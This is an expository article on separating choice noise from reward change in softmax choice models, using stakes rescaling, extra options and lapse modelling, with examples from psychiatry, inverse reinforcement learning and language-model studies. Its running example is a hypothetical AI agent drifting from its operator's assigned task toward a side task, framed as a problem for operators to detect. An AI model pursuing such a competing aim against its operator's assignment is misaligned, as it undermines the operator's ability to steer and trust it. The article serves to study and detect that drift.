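# Separating choice noise from reward change by varying stakes, adding options of known value and repeating choices

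## Why choices alone cannot tell noise from a change in reward

A choice model gives the probability that an agent picks each option, based on what the agent values. The agent may be a person, an animal or an AI system. Economists use such models to estimate what workers want from a job, psychologists to describe how patients respond to reward, and machine-learning researchers to recover the goal behind an expert's recorded actions. All of them use the model to infer values from choices. Since no agent chooses with perfect consistency, the model also needs a term for randomness. When an agent's choices change, its values or its randomness may have changed, and under the most common choice model both explanations often fit the data equally well.

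The difference matters because an agent that makes more mistakes than before needs a different remedy from one that has begun to pursue another goal.

### The softmax rule

The common model is the softmax rule, which economists know as the logit model. Write r(a) for the reward of option a, meaning whatever worth the option has for the agent. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / [sum over all options b of exp(r(b)/τ)]

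The choice temperature τ measures how random the agent's choices are for given reward differences. The agent takes the best option almost every time when τ is close to zero and picks nearly at random when τ is very large.

For two options A and B the rule becomes simpler if one looks at log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities:

log odds of A over B = (r(A) − r(B)) / τ

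At log odds of 0, the agent picks A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% at log odds of 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect the choice probabilities, because the formula uses only reward differences. Multiplying every reward and τ by the same positive number c does not affect them either, since c(r(A) − r(B)) / (cτ) = (r(A) − r(B)) / τ. For example, an agent with doubled rewards and a doubled temperature makes each choice with the same probability. The log odds of choosing A over B equal (r(A) − r(B)) / τ, and the log odds for all pairs of options determine all the choice probabilities. Two descriptions of an agent therefore predict the same behaviour if and only if they agree on every reward difference divided by τ.

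Counting the unknowns also shows the problem. With n options, the choice probabilities give n − 1 independent log odds, but there are n unknowns, namely the n − 1 reward differences and the temperature τ. Watching the agent for longer does not change this. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data from a given design would determine its value. Softmax choices identify the ratios of the reward differences to τ, but not the differences or τ separately.

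The ambiguity remains under both standard justifications for the rule, which Kang (2026) compares in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. In the econometric version, the agent always takes the option it likes best, but the observer misses part of what it likes. Each option carries a private random shock ε(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the agent picks the option with the largest r(a) + τε(a). Dividing these sums by τ does not change their order. In the machine-learning version, the agent chooses its own probabilities to maximise expected reward plus τ times their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Dividing this objective by τ does not change which probabilities maximise it. Kang proves that the two versions produce the same behaviour, so we cannot even tell from the agent's choices whether their randomness comes from hidden tastes or from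 a liking for variety.

Both traditions handle the extra unknown by setting the scale of the noise to 1 by convention. This is harmless when predicting one agent under stable conditions, but it is a substantive assumption when comparing an agent with its earlier self. An analyst who sets τ to 1 on both dates assumes that the noise did not change, and so will attribute every difference in behaviour to a difference in reward. An analyst who holds the rewards fixed and refits τ will attribute every difference to noise instead, and the choices support that assumption no better.

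### An agent that drifts from its task

Suppose an agent can work on the task its operator assigned or on a side task. The assigned task earns 4 points and the side task earns 2. At first the agent picks the assigned task 88% of the time, which is a log odds of 2. Some weeks later it picks the assigned task only 73% of the time, a log odds of 1. The points offered for each task have not changed.

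To see what could have happened, split the reward into parts. Let w be the payoff weight, or how much the agent values one point. Let b be an unscaled preference, a pull toward the assigned task that does not grow or shrink with the points. (A pull toward the side task makes b negative.) Then

log odds = (w × (4 − 2) + b) / τ

Start with w = 1, b = 0 and τ = 1, which gives the observed 2. Three different changes bring it down to 1:

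- The agent became noisier. Its temperature doubled to τ = 2, and it wants exactly what it wanted before.
- The side task became more attractive for reasons unconnected with points, so that b fell to −1.
- The agent cares less about the stated payoffs. Its payoff weight halved to w = 0.5.

Mixtures also work, such as a temperature of 1.5 with b = −0.5. Any combination that satisfies the equation fits the two observed percentages perfectly, so ten thousand more choices between these two tasks would only confirm the 73%, without showing which combination is correct.

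An operator would want to know which of these changes occurred. If the temperature rose, the agent still has the same aim but makes more mistakes. If the side task gained appeal, the agent has acquired a competing aim, which is a case of objective drift, a change over time in what its choices favour. A lower payoff weight is harder to classify. The agent has gained no new aim, but the payoffs its operator uses to steer it now have half as much influence on its choices.

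### Shrinking every difference, or changing the ratios between them

More options help with part of this. Add a third possibility, waiting idle, which pays nothing. With the original values the rewards are 4 for the assigned task, 2 for the side task and 0 for waiting. The softmax rule then gives these shares when all three are on offer:

| State of the agent | Assigned task | Side task | Waiting |
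|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature doubled, or payoff weight halved | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Side task more attractive by 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |

In both changed states, the agent chooses the assigned task over the side task by 73 to 27 when it considers only those two. The states differ in how often the agent waits. A higher temperature makes the choice probabilities of all the options more equal, so the agent waits far more often. A more attractive side task draws choices away from both the assigned task and waiting, but doesn't change the ratio between them.

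The third option reveals changes in the ratio of the reward gaps. Originally, the reward gap between the assigned task and waiting was twice the gap between the assigned task and the side task. Changing the temperature cannot alter that factor of two, because the temperature divides both gaps by the same number. If the factor moves to four, as it does when the side task gains appeal, then the rewards have changed, provided that the agent follows the softmax rule on both dates.

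A changed ratio shows that the rewards changed, but the temperature may have changed too. The last row of the table would look the same if τ had doubled and every reward gap were twice the size assumed in that row.

Adding options does not help if the ratios between reward differences have not changed. A uniform shrinking of all reward differences changes each option's predicted share in the same way as a matching rise in temperature, however many options are in the set. If the payoff weight scales all of the agent's preferences, halving it shrinks every reward difference uniformly, so it shares a row with the doubled temperature.

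The difference between noise and a change in valuation can matter even when no choice reveals it, unless choices are the only evidence and the only thing of interest. The two can have separate causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work on the other. In humans, for example, researchers have tied choice randomness to the brain's noradrenaline system and reward learning to dopamine, so a drug that acts on one system may not help with a fault in the other.

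### Temperature has units

The exponent r/τ must be a pure number, so τ has the same units as r. If rewards are in euros, τ is in euros and 1/τ is in "per euro". Converting the rewards to cents multiplies τ by 100 but does not change anyone's behaviour.

*Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation* (Smith and Peters, 2022) provides a clear case, though that was not its aim. Forty participants each made 192 choices between a smaller immediate sum (10 or 20 euros) and a larger sum delayed by up to 122 days. Smith and Peters modelled an amount A delayed by D days as worth A/(1 + kD), where k is the person's discount rate, and applied the softmax rule to those values. They fitted this model to the same choices twice, once with the amounts in euros and once with each amount divided by the largest delayed reward in its condition, which works out at 38 euros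 where the immediate sum was 10 and 76 euros where it was 20.

The inverse temperature was 0.43 with absolute amounts and 27.23 with normalised ones. This is a 63-fold increase, within the range of 38 to 76 expected from the two divisors. The logarithm of the discount rate was −4.44 both times, which means that a delay of about 85 days halves the value of a reward. Estimates still depended on the units when response times were added to the model. In one such version, the coefficient linking value differences to decision speed rose from 0.77 to 39.44.

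The discount rate was unaffected because it depends on a ratio, the worth of a delayed euro relative to that of an immediate one. The inverse temperature is not a ratio of this kind. Its value was 0.43 in one publication and 27.23 in another for the same people, so the higher value is not evidence that they chose more consistently.

Choice sensitivity, w/τ, is how steeply choice probabilities respond to stated payoffs. An experimenter can measure it and compare it across dates as long as the payoff unit stays the same, because units such as euros and points have a public definition. The temperature τ alone cannot be compared this way, because its unit is the agent's own reward and no outside standard fixes the size of that unit from one date to the next.

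### Three things named temperature

The word "temperature" also has other uses, which are confusing when the agent is a language model. The choice temperature τ describes behaviour. Nobody sets it, so a researcher has to infer it from choices, with all the difficulties above.

The decoding temperature T is a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software divides these scores by T before it draws a token at random. τ can change even when T stays constant. If further training moves the logits closer together, the model's choices become more random.

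During training, an entropy coefficient α rewards randomness and a KL coefficient β penalises departure from a reference model. Both can be confused with the choice temperature, because some researchers also call α a temperature and psychologists commonly use β for the inverse of the choice temperature.

### The problem in inverse reinforcement learning and psychiatry

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In tasks with many steps, the reward function is ambiguous in more ways than its scale.

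Skalse and Abate stress a second difficulty, which is that the researcher must assume some model of how rewards turn into actions, and that model will be wrong to some degree. Learning the model from the data doesn't easily solve this. They cite 2018 impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning both an agent's reward and how it chooses from a single stream of behaviour. A learner that favours the simplest joint explanation can always arrive at degenerate solutions. Deciding between a higher τ and smaller rewards is a small, exact instance of this joint learning problem.

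The same problem arises in psychiatric research on anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure that is a core symptom of depression. A natural hypothesis is that rewards are worth less to anhedonic people. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, using 392 sessions from six experiments. Participants saw a cartoon face with a long or short mouth for a tenth of a second and reported which it was. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so when participants were unsure, they could earn more by choosing the mouth that was rewarded more often.

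Huys and colleagues modelled how that lean develops. In their model, the participant compares the outcome of each trial with an expectation, Q, and moves Q toward the outcome by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction is the learning rate. A payment has the value ρ in this comparison, where ρ is the participant's reward sensitivity. People with higher scores for anhedonic depression had lower ρ, but their scores showed no such relation to learning rate. Comparisons between diagnosed groups showed a similar but weaker pattern.

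The model contained no temperature. If expectations start at zero, Q is always ρ times a weighted average of past outcomes, and a softmax rule with a temperature would divide that by τ. Choices would then depend on ρ/τ, which is equivalent to w/τ in the running example. Huys and colleagues note that an inverse temperature could substitute exactly for ρ, and that the task cannot distinguish a patient for whom money means less from one who chooses more erratically.

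In principle, the task offers a way to tell noise from a change in reward. The model also has a term for the influence of the instruction to report the mouth correctly, and a rise in temperature would weaken that influence in the same proportion as the influence of money. But this comparison assumes that depression doesn't change how much people care about following instructions, and the term also reflects how well they could see the mouth.

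The later literature has described the same finding as both lower reward sensitivity and higher temperature. The meta-analysis by Huys and colleagues reported lower reward sensitivity in anhedonia, but Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, cite it as evidence of higher temperature. They call value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". They also simulated 10,000 runs of a task with a choice between a sure $0.50 and a 50% chance of $1. The simulated agents' choices clearly reflected their attitude to risk at low temperatures, but at high temperatures they gambled about half the time whatever their attitude. A noisy group can therefore appear to have different preferences from a consistent one. Larger samples, one of the remedies Robinson and Chase suggest, make the estimate of a ratio such as ρ/τ more precise but cannot separate ρ from τ.

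Varying the size of outcomes did not separate choice noise from a change in reward either. In *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity* (Pulcu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 40 currently depressed patients, 39 recovered patients and 40 healthy volunteers did a task in which the size of wins and losses varied from trial to trial. The depressed group was less sensitive to both wins and losses, with no difference in learning rate. Pulcu and colleagues note that their sensitivity parameters are mathematically identical to inverse temperatures, and that they cannot tell whether sensitivity or inverse temperature changed.

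Leaving the temperature out of the equations does not separate valuation from noise. Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) left it out for that purpose in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, but by the argument of Huys and colleagues, the estimated sensitivities then include the noise. When Ramaswamy and colleagues simulated choices from known parameter values and refitted the model, the estimates of reward sensitivity correlated with the true values at 0.96 or better. But the simulation fixed the temperature at 1, so it can only show that the model recovers the ratio of sensitivity to temperature. The study found no difference between 111 anhedonic and 95 non-anhedonic participants. This null result is less ambiguous than a positive one would be, because valuation and noise would have had to change in proportion to cancel out.

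It is unclear whether patients differ in this ratio. In *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, Pike and Robinson (2022) pooled earlier studies with a new simulation method. Their main finding was that patients learned faster from punishment. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* reports that Pike and Robinson found lower inverse temperatures in patients with a conventional pooling method, but not with the simulation method.

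Clinical trials also describe this parameter in two ways. In *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, Harlé, Stein and colleagues (2026) assigned 50 anhedonic people to a computerised reward-learning exercise or a sham version. Inverse temperature, the tendency to pick the option the model predicted to be most rewarding, increased more in the active group. Harlé and colleagues interpret it as a measure of reward maximisation or reward sensitivity. The exercise may have made the points matter more to these participants, or it may have made their choices less haphazard. Either change would raise the parameter.

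## What rescaling the payoffs can reveal

An experimenter can rescale a choice by multiplying every stated payoff by the same known factor. Halving the payoffs, for example, reduces 4 points for one task and 2 for another to 2 and 1. This changes how much the points influence the agent's choice, but should not change any liking for a task that is unrelated to points. A rise in choice temperature weakens both influences in the same proportion. Offering the same two tasks at several payoff levels can therefore reveal differences that would not be visible at a single level.

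### The slope, the intercept and the switching point

Call the factor the stakes multiplier, s, and let d be the difference between the two stated payoffs before rescaling. The payoff weight w, the unscaled preference b and the choice temperature τ keep their earlier meanings. The log odds of choosing the assigned task over the side task become

log odds = (w × s × d + b) / τ

Plotted against s, this is a straight line with slope wd/τ. Its intercept, the height at s = 0, is b/τ. Doubling τ halves both numbers but leaves their ratio unchanged, and that ratio fixes where the line crosses zero:

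s* = −b / (wd)

When the payoffs are multiplied by s*, the agent picks each task half the time, so s* is the switching point. It does not depend on τ. The payoff gap at that point is s*d = −b/w points, just large enough to offset the unscaled preference. This assumes that τ stays the same as the stakes change, which fails if the agent chooses more carefully when more is at stake.

The drifting agent from the earlier example first chose the assigned task 88% of the time, and later 73%. That example started with w = 1 and b = 0, but other starting values fit the 88% equally well. Suppose instead that w = 1.5, b = −1 and τ = 1, so the agent somewhat likes the side task apart from its points. The payoffs of 4 and 2 give d = 2 and wd = 3, so the log odds are 3s − 1, which is still 2 at the original stakes (s = 1). The agent's preference switches at s = 1/3, where the assigned task earns only two-thirds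 of a point more than the side task.

Any of three changes brings the log odds at s = 1 down to 1. The temperature may have doubled, the side task may have become more appealing, lowering b to −2, or the payoff weight may have dropped by a third, from 1.5 to 1. The table gives the share of choices that go to the assigned task in each case.

| State of the agent | Log odds | Switching point | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
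|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3s − 1 | 1/3 | 26.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Temperature doubled | (3s − 1)/2 | 1/3 | 37.8% | 56.2% | 73.1% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Side task more attractive | 3s − 2 | 2/3 | 11.9% | 37.8% | 73.1% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Payoff weight reduced | 2s − 1 | 1/2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

### Why low stakes are more informative

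The three changed agents are indistinguishable at s = 1. Halving the payoffs separates their highest and lowest shares by 18 percentage points, and removing the payoffs separates them by 26 points. Doubling the payoffs separates them by less than 6 points, and quadrupling them by less than half a point.

The three agents are hard to tell apart by their choices at high stakes, even though the three lines keep moving apart as the stakes rise. At s = 4 the log odds are 5.5, 10 and 7, so almost every choice goes to the assigned task. In 10,000 choices, the agent with the doubled temperature would pick the side task about 41 times, the agent with the reduced payoff weight about 9 times, and the agent with the stronger liking for the side task perhaps once or not at all. Even a small rate of lapses, meaning choices made without regard to the options' values, would swamp these differences.

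Noise also has a distinctive effect at low stakes. Doubling the temperature adds noise, which moves every share toward 50%. This lowers the share of the assigned task at s = 1 but raises it at s = 0, from 26.9% to 37.8%. A fall in b alone or w alone cannot raise the assigned task's share at any stakes.

Testing only at zero stakes would miss a change in payoff weight, however. With no points on offer, the choice depends only on b/τ, so the agent with the reduced payoff weight behaves exactly as it did before. The change appears at s = 0.5, where the agent's share falls from 62% to 50%. A useful design therefore includes stakes near zero and some intermediate levels.

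Rescaling can reach the switching point only if the unscaled preference and the payoffs favour different tasks. If b were +1 instead of −1, the agent would favour the assigned task even with nothing at stake, and s* would be −1/3. The experimenter would have to reverse the payoffs to reach this point, so that the side task earned two-thirds of a point more than the assigned task. The formula would still apply, because the payoffs enter it only through their difference.

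Without choices on both sides of the switching point, the experimenter has to extrapolate the line, and small errors in its slope become large errors in where it crosses zero. Walasek and Stewart report a related difficulty in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*. They simulated people who accept or reject coin-toss gambles with gains and losses between $2 and $20. In this task, loss aversion, or how much more a lost dollar counts than a gained one, is the slope for losses divided by the slope for gains. Sensitivity cancels out of this ratio, as τ cancels out of the switching point.

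The ratio was still hard to estimate. When its true value was 2.25, the estimate from 100 gambles fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and exceeded 2.62 in another 30%. Errors in the ratio traded off against errors in the intercept, which represented a general readiness to accept gambles. But estimates of the share of gambles that a simulated person would accept were almost perfect. In a rescaling experiment, the shares accepted at the stakes actually offered are likewise more reliable than a slope or intercept inferred from them.

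### What the slope and intercept leave open

A straight line has only a slope and an intercept, which aren't enough to determine the three unknowns w, b and τ. Multiplying all three by the same constant gives the same line, whatever stakes the experimenter chooses.

This ambiguity affects the last row of the table. A reduced payoff weight changed the log odds from 3s − 1 to 2s − 1. Suppose instead that w stayed at 1.5 while τ rose from 1 to 1.5 and b fell from −1 to −1.5. The log odds would be (3s − 1.5)/1.5, which is also 2s − 1, so the two agents have the same choice probabilities at all stakes. The first agent cares less about points, while the second cares about them as much as before but makes noisier choices and likes the side task more.

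The ratio b/w is the same under both accounts. Since the switching point moved from 1/3 to 1/2, the side task's extra appeal rose from two-thirds of a point to a full point. A change in temperature alone could not move the switching point, so under the model at least some of the agent's values must have changed. An unchanged switching point is weaker evidence. The flatter line (3s − 1)/2 fits a doubled temperature, but it also fits a proportional shrinking of the agent's preferences, in which the temperature stays at 1 while w halves to 0.75 and b halves to −0.5.

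To go further, the experimenter has to assume that one of the three quantities stayed constant. Applied to the change from 3s − 1 to 2s − 1, the possible assumptions give these answers:

| What the experimenter assumes stayed constant | What the line then implies |
|---|---|
| Temperature τ | w fell by a third, b did not change |
| Payoff weight w | τ rose by half, b moved from −1 to −1.5 |
| Unscaled preference b, if it is not zero | τ did not change, w fell by a third |

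Assuming a constant τ is the least attractive of these, because it rules out in advance the change in noise that the experiment was meant to detect. Assuming a constant w means measuring the other changes against the stated payoff, which is reasonable only if there is independent reason to think the agent still values a point as it did. Assuming a constant b means measuring them against an attraction whose strength the experimenter never set. One could instead assume that only one of the three quantities changed, without saying which. The line then identifies it, because a fall in b lowers only the intercept, a fall in w lowers only the slope, and a rise in τ shrinks both by the same factor.

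Some models avoid the extra unknown by fixing the scale of the values. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, fits a person's weights on several rewards and requires the weights to add up to 1, so the temperature has a unique value. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which includes an application to language models, sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This separates sensitivity from the scale of utility, provided that the agent faces options with different expected utilities.

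Both conventions make estimates well defined, but neither lets us detect a change in the overall strength of an agent's preferences. If a person came to care half as much about every reward, the estimated weights would stay the same, because they must sum to 1, and the estimated temperature would double.

Rescaling cannot separate w from τ if b = 0. The log odds are then s × wd/τ, a line through the origin, so the switching point is always zero and does not help distinguish them. With the original values of w = 1 and b = 0, doubling the temperature and halving the payoff weight both turn log odds of 2s into log odds of s. Each predicts 62% at half stakes, 73% at full stakes and 88% at double stakes. The experimenter can still recognise a side task that gained appeal, because the agent would then choose the assigned task only 27% of the time at zero stakes instead of 50%. To tell a higher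 temperature from a lower payoff weight, however, the experimenter must know or assume that either w or τ stayed the same.

### Whether noise also weakens the unscaled preference

The formula divides b by τ, so a noisier agent responds less to both the points and its liking for the side task. This assumes that b represents a kind of pull that noise weakens. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, make the opposite assumption in a softmax rule for choices under deadlines. In their rule, noise divides each option's utility but not its bias, which represents prior information and memory. Someone with no time to think chooses entirely by bias, and someone with unlimited time picks the best option.

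In the notation used here, their rule gives

log odds = (w × s × d)/τ + b

The switching point is now −bτ/(wd), which depends on temperature. In the running example, doubling τ changes the log odds from 3s − 1 to 1.5s − 1 and moves the switching point from 1/3 to 2/3. An experimenter who used the earlier formula would conclude that the payoff weight had halved, when the agent had only become noisier. Walasek and Stewart's model of gambles has the same feature. Its bias toward accepting is not scaled by sensitivity, so the gains and losses at which a person is indifferent depend partly on sensitivity.

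Dividing b by τ makes sense if b is a liking that the agent weighs against the points, since an error in the weighing affects both. A habit or default is different because it may guide the choice when the weighing fails. The two versions also differ at zero stakes. If noise acts on b, a noisier agent chooses the assigned task at a rate closer to 50%. If b is a bias of the kind Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, a noisier agent still chooses it 27% of the time.

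An experimenter could test this by changing the noise in a way that is unlikely to change values, such as shortening the time to decide. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) offers some support for this method. It modelled the choices of 30 people solving puzzles using a prior, a utility and an inverse temperature, and found that inverse temperature rose steadily, and roughly logarithmically, with the time allowed. If the switching point stays the same under time pressure, dividing b by τ is a reasonable description of the agent. If it moves, a shift in the switching point between two dates is no longer good evidence that the agent's values changed.

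### When value is not proportional to payoff

So far we have assumed that doubling a payoff doubles its value to the agent. This is often untrue of people, since a second hundred euros may add less value than the first. A common model is a power function, in which a payoff x is worth x to the power a. An exponent a below 1 means diminishing returns.

Multiplying a payoff by s then multiplies its value by s to the power a. If D is the difference between the two values at the original stakes, the log odds are

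log odds = (w × s^a × D + b) / τ

The log odds form a straight line when plotted against s^a, but a curve when plotted against s. Suppose that a = 0.5, so that value is the square root of the payoff, and that wD = 3, b = −1 and τ = 1. The log odds are then 3√s − 1, which is 2 at the original stakes and 5 at four times those stakes. An analyst who tested only these two levels and drew a straight line between them would get a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1. This intercept has the wrong sign, and implies that the agent would choose the assigned task 73% of the time with nothing at stake, when it would actually do so 27% of the time.

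Estimating the slope, intercept and exponent takes at least three levels of stakes, and checking the shape of the curve takes a fourth. Even then, the exponent may not explain a bend in the line, because noise that grows with the stakes can produce the same bend.

Using more than two stake levels also guards against mistaking an irregular response to one amount for a general effect of stakes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A tenfold larger prize moved a model's average choice share by at most 4.4 percentage points, consistent with game theory, which predicts no effect of scale here. Yet in one condition, Gemma 4 chose "Left" in 20.8% of its immediate answers with a prize of $10, 39.8% with $100 and 24.8% with $1,000. The first two amounts alone would have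 suggested a strong response to stakes.

Curvature causes fewer problems for the switching point than for the slope and intercept. In the square-root example, the switching point is s = 1/9, and doubling the temperature doesn't change it. An experimenter can find it without knowing the exponent by lowering the payoffs until the agent splits its choices evenly. The switching point moves if the exponent changes, but that is a change in how the agent values payoffs, so the experimenter would be right to conclude that its values changed.

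### Sensitivity in units that depend on the exponent

Curvature also makes it harder to compare choice sensitivity, w/τ, between agents or dates. Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2019) explain why in *Psychological parameters have units*, using dimensional analysis, which checks that the units in an equation match. If payoffs are in euros, x^a is in euros to the power a, so the sensitivity that multiplies it must be in euros to the power −a for the units to cancel. Two people with different values of a therefore have sensitivities in different units, and Stewart and colleagues call comparing them "meaningless and forbidden".

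A change of currency unit shows why. Suppose Anna has an exponent of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5, while Ben has an exponent of 1.2 and a sensitivity of 1, with payoffs in euros. Ben's sensitivity is twice Anna's. If the analyst records the same payoffs in cents, the analyst must divide Anna's sensitivity by 100^0.8, or about 40, and Ben's by 100^1.2, or about 251. Anna's sensitivity is now 0.0126 and Ben's is 0.0040, so she appears to be three times as sensitive as he is, even though their choices haven't changed.

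*Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example with a gamble that pays 80 or 20 with equal probability. A person with an exponent of 0.8 finds it as good as a sure 48, and a person with an exponent of 1.2 finds it as good as a sure 52. If each is offered a sure amount two units below that figure, and both have a sensitivity of 1, the model predicts that the first person will take the gamble 68% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The second person's sensitivity would have to fall to 0.15 to bring the 99% down to 68%.

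The remedy that Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur propose, as Olschewski and colleagues write it, is to turn values back into money before applying the softmax rule. For a gamble that pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, the calculation is

m = [p × x₁^a + (1 − p) × x₂^a]^(1/a)

The result, m, is the sure amount the agent likes as much as the gamble. The softmax rule then uses differences in m, so sensitivity is measured per euro whatever the exponent. In the example, both people face a gap of about two units. With a sensitivity of 0.37 per unit, each takes the gamble about two-thirds of the time.

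Olschewski and colleagues tested the remedy, converting values to money, by simulating choices and refitting the model. Without the conversion, runs that overestimated the exponent tended to underestimate sensitivity (the errors had a correlation of about −0.7). The conversion left only a weak correlation and made the estimates of sensitivity far more accurate, but it did not improve the estimates of the exponent.

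The conversion also changes what the model predicts when stakes rise. Multiplying all payoffs by s multiplies m by s, so the log odds are again a straight line in s, even for an agent with a curved value function. Without the conversion, they grow with s^a. With a = 0.5 and no unscaled preference, quadrupling the payoffs quadruples the log odds under the converted model but only doubles them under the original one. The conversion therefore assumes that noise enters when the agent compares amounts of money, not utilities. A rescaling experiment can test this assumption if the agent's exponent is known from other evidence, such as the sure amounts it finds as good as various gambles.

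Extreme risk aversion causes a further problem in the unconverted model. As the exponent approaches zero, x^a approaches 1 for every payoff, so differences in value vanish and the agent appears to choose at random. With a sensitivity of 10, an agent with an exponent of 0.5 choosing between the gamble on 80 or 20 and a sure 46 picks the sure amount 68% of the time. An agent with an exponent of 0.1 is much more averse to risk, but picks it only 54% of the time. In money, the gamble is worth 45 to the first agent and 41 to the second, so the converted model correctly predicts that the second will choose the sure amount more often.

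*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in its own model, which treats a language model's logits as utilities and assumes that the same factor converts utility differences into logits for every prompt. If that factor differed between high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, the difference would look like curvature.

Ignoring the units can produce false findings as well as hide real ones. Vincent and Stewart (2020), in *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, examine a variant of the discounting model that Smith and Peters used. This variant raises the delay D to a power q, so that a reward keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kD^q) of its value, and k is in "per day to the power q". A k of 0.05 means that a reward loses half its value in 20 days if q = 1, but in about 72 days if q = 0.7. They fix this by putting the constant inside the power, as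 (κD)^q, where κ = k^(1/q) is always in "per day" and 1/κ is the delay that halves the value. Unlike the conversion to money, this step only relabels the parameters, without changing any prediction.

In one of Vincent and Stewart's simulations, an experimental treatment changed q but not κ, yet an analysis of k showed an apparent difference in discounting. In another, two groups differed in κ, but variation in q within each group could hide the difference when k was analyzed. Fixing q at 1 avoided the mixed units but biased the discount rate, much as the straight line through two stakes levels gave the wrong intercept above. They also warn against converting group averages, because the exponent differs from person to person. Similarly, when one agent is measured at two dates, each estimate needs the exponent for its own date, or a change in curvature will be mistaken for a change in noise.

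## Occasional random choices versus noise that shrinks with value

The rescaling analysis assumed that all of an agent's mistakes follow the softmax rule, so that they become rarer as the gap in value between the options widens. But a tired person may press the wrong key, or a language model may return a garbled answer, whether two points or two thousand are at stake. Such lapses distort estimates of choice temperature and can make an agent's noise or values appear to change when they haven't. Rescaling the payoffs can help to distinguish lapses from softmax errors, because only softmax errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

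### The ceiling left by lapses

Let ε be the lapse rate, meaning the share of choices that are lapses. If a lapsing agent picks each of two options half the time, then

P(A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × (softmax probability of A)

Raising the stakes pushes the softmax probability of choosing the better option toward 1. Lapses still occur at rate ε, and half of them result in the worse option, so the better option's share levels off at 1 − ε/2.

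Consider an agent with no unscaled preference that picks the better option 88.1% of the time at the original stakes. It may have log odds of 2 and never lapse, or it may lapse on 10% of its choices and have log odds of about 2.49 on the rest. The table shows how often it would pick the better option in each case.

| Stakes multiplier | No lapses | 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 74.8% |
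| 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

Low stakes were the most useful for separating a higher temperature from a change in values, but they are nearly useless for separating lapses from noise that shrinks with value. At half stakes, the two agents differ by less than 2 percentage points. At four times the stakes, the lapsing agent would make about five mistakes in 100 choices, and the other would most likely make none. Detecting both lapses and changes in value therefore requires both low and high stakes.

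Lapses could also explain why the drifting agent went from choosing its assigned task 88% of the time to 73%. A lapse rate of 39% would produce this drop with no change in temperature or values. Assuming the agent has no unscaled preference, quadrupling the stakes would raise the 73% to 98% if its temperature had doubled, but only to 80% if it had begun to lapse.

Lapses bend the straight line that log odds should follow as the stakes are rescaled. The agent with 10% lapses has observed log odds of 2.00 at the original stakes, 2.82 at double stakes and 2.94 at quadruple stakes. A straight line through the first two values has an intercept of 1.18, which implies that the agent would choose the same option 76% of the time with nothing at stake, when it would actually do so 50% of the time. Diminishing returns also bend the line, but they let the log odds keep growing, whereas lapses keep them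 below a fixed limit.

### Leaving lapses out of the model

Perception researchers face the same problem when they measure how well an observer detects signals of different strengths. They fit a curve whose slope corresponds to choice sensitivity. Wichmann and Hill (2001) give the example of a hypothetical observer who makes 50 choices between two alternatives at each of six signal strengths. On the last trial at the strongest signal, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. That mistake lowers the score at this strength from 100% to 98%. In a model without lapses, it also cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When the model includes a lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

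One trial in 300 can do this because the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. At log odds of 8, a softmax model without lapses predicts one mistake in about 3,000 choices. A mistake there sharply lowers the likelihood, and the model can make it more probable only by flattening the whole curve.

A flatter curve looks like a higher choice temperature. Suppose the agent with 10% lapses makes equal numbers of choices at half, normal, double and quadruple stakes. With plenty of data, a softmax model without lapses would estimate log odds of 1.28 at the original stakes. The true figure for the agent's non-lapse choices is 2.49, so the analyst would conclude that its temperature was almost twice as high as it is. Using only half and normal stakes would give an estimate of 2.06, so most of the error comes from the easy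 choices at double and quadruple stakes.

In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with lapse rates of up to 5%, using between 120 and 960 trials. Models that ignored lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. Adding trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing this bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6% reduced the bias with 240 trials and essentially removed it with 480 or more.

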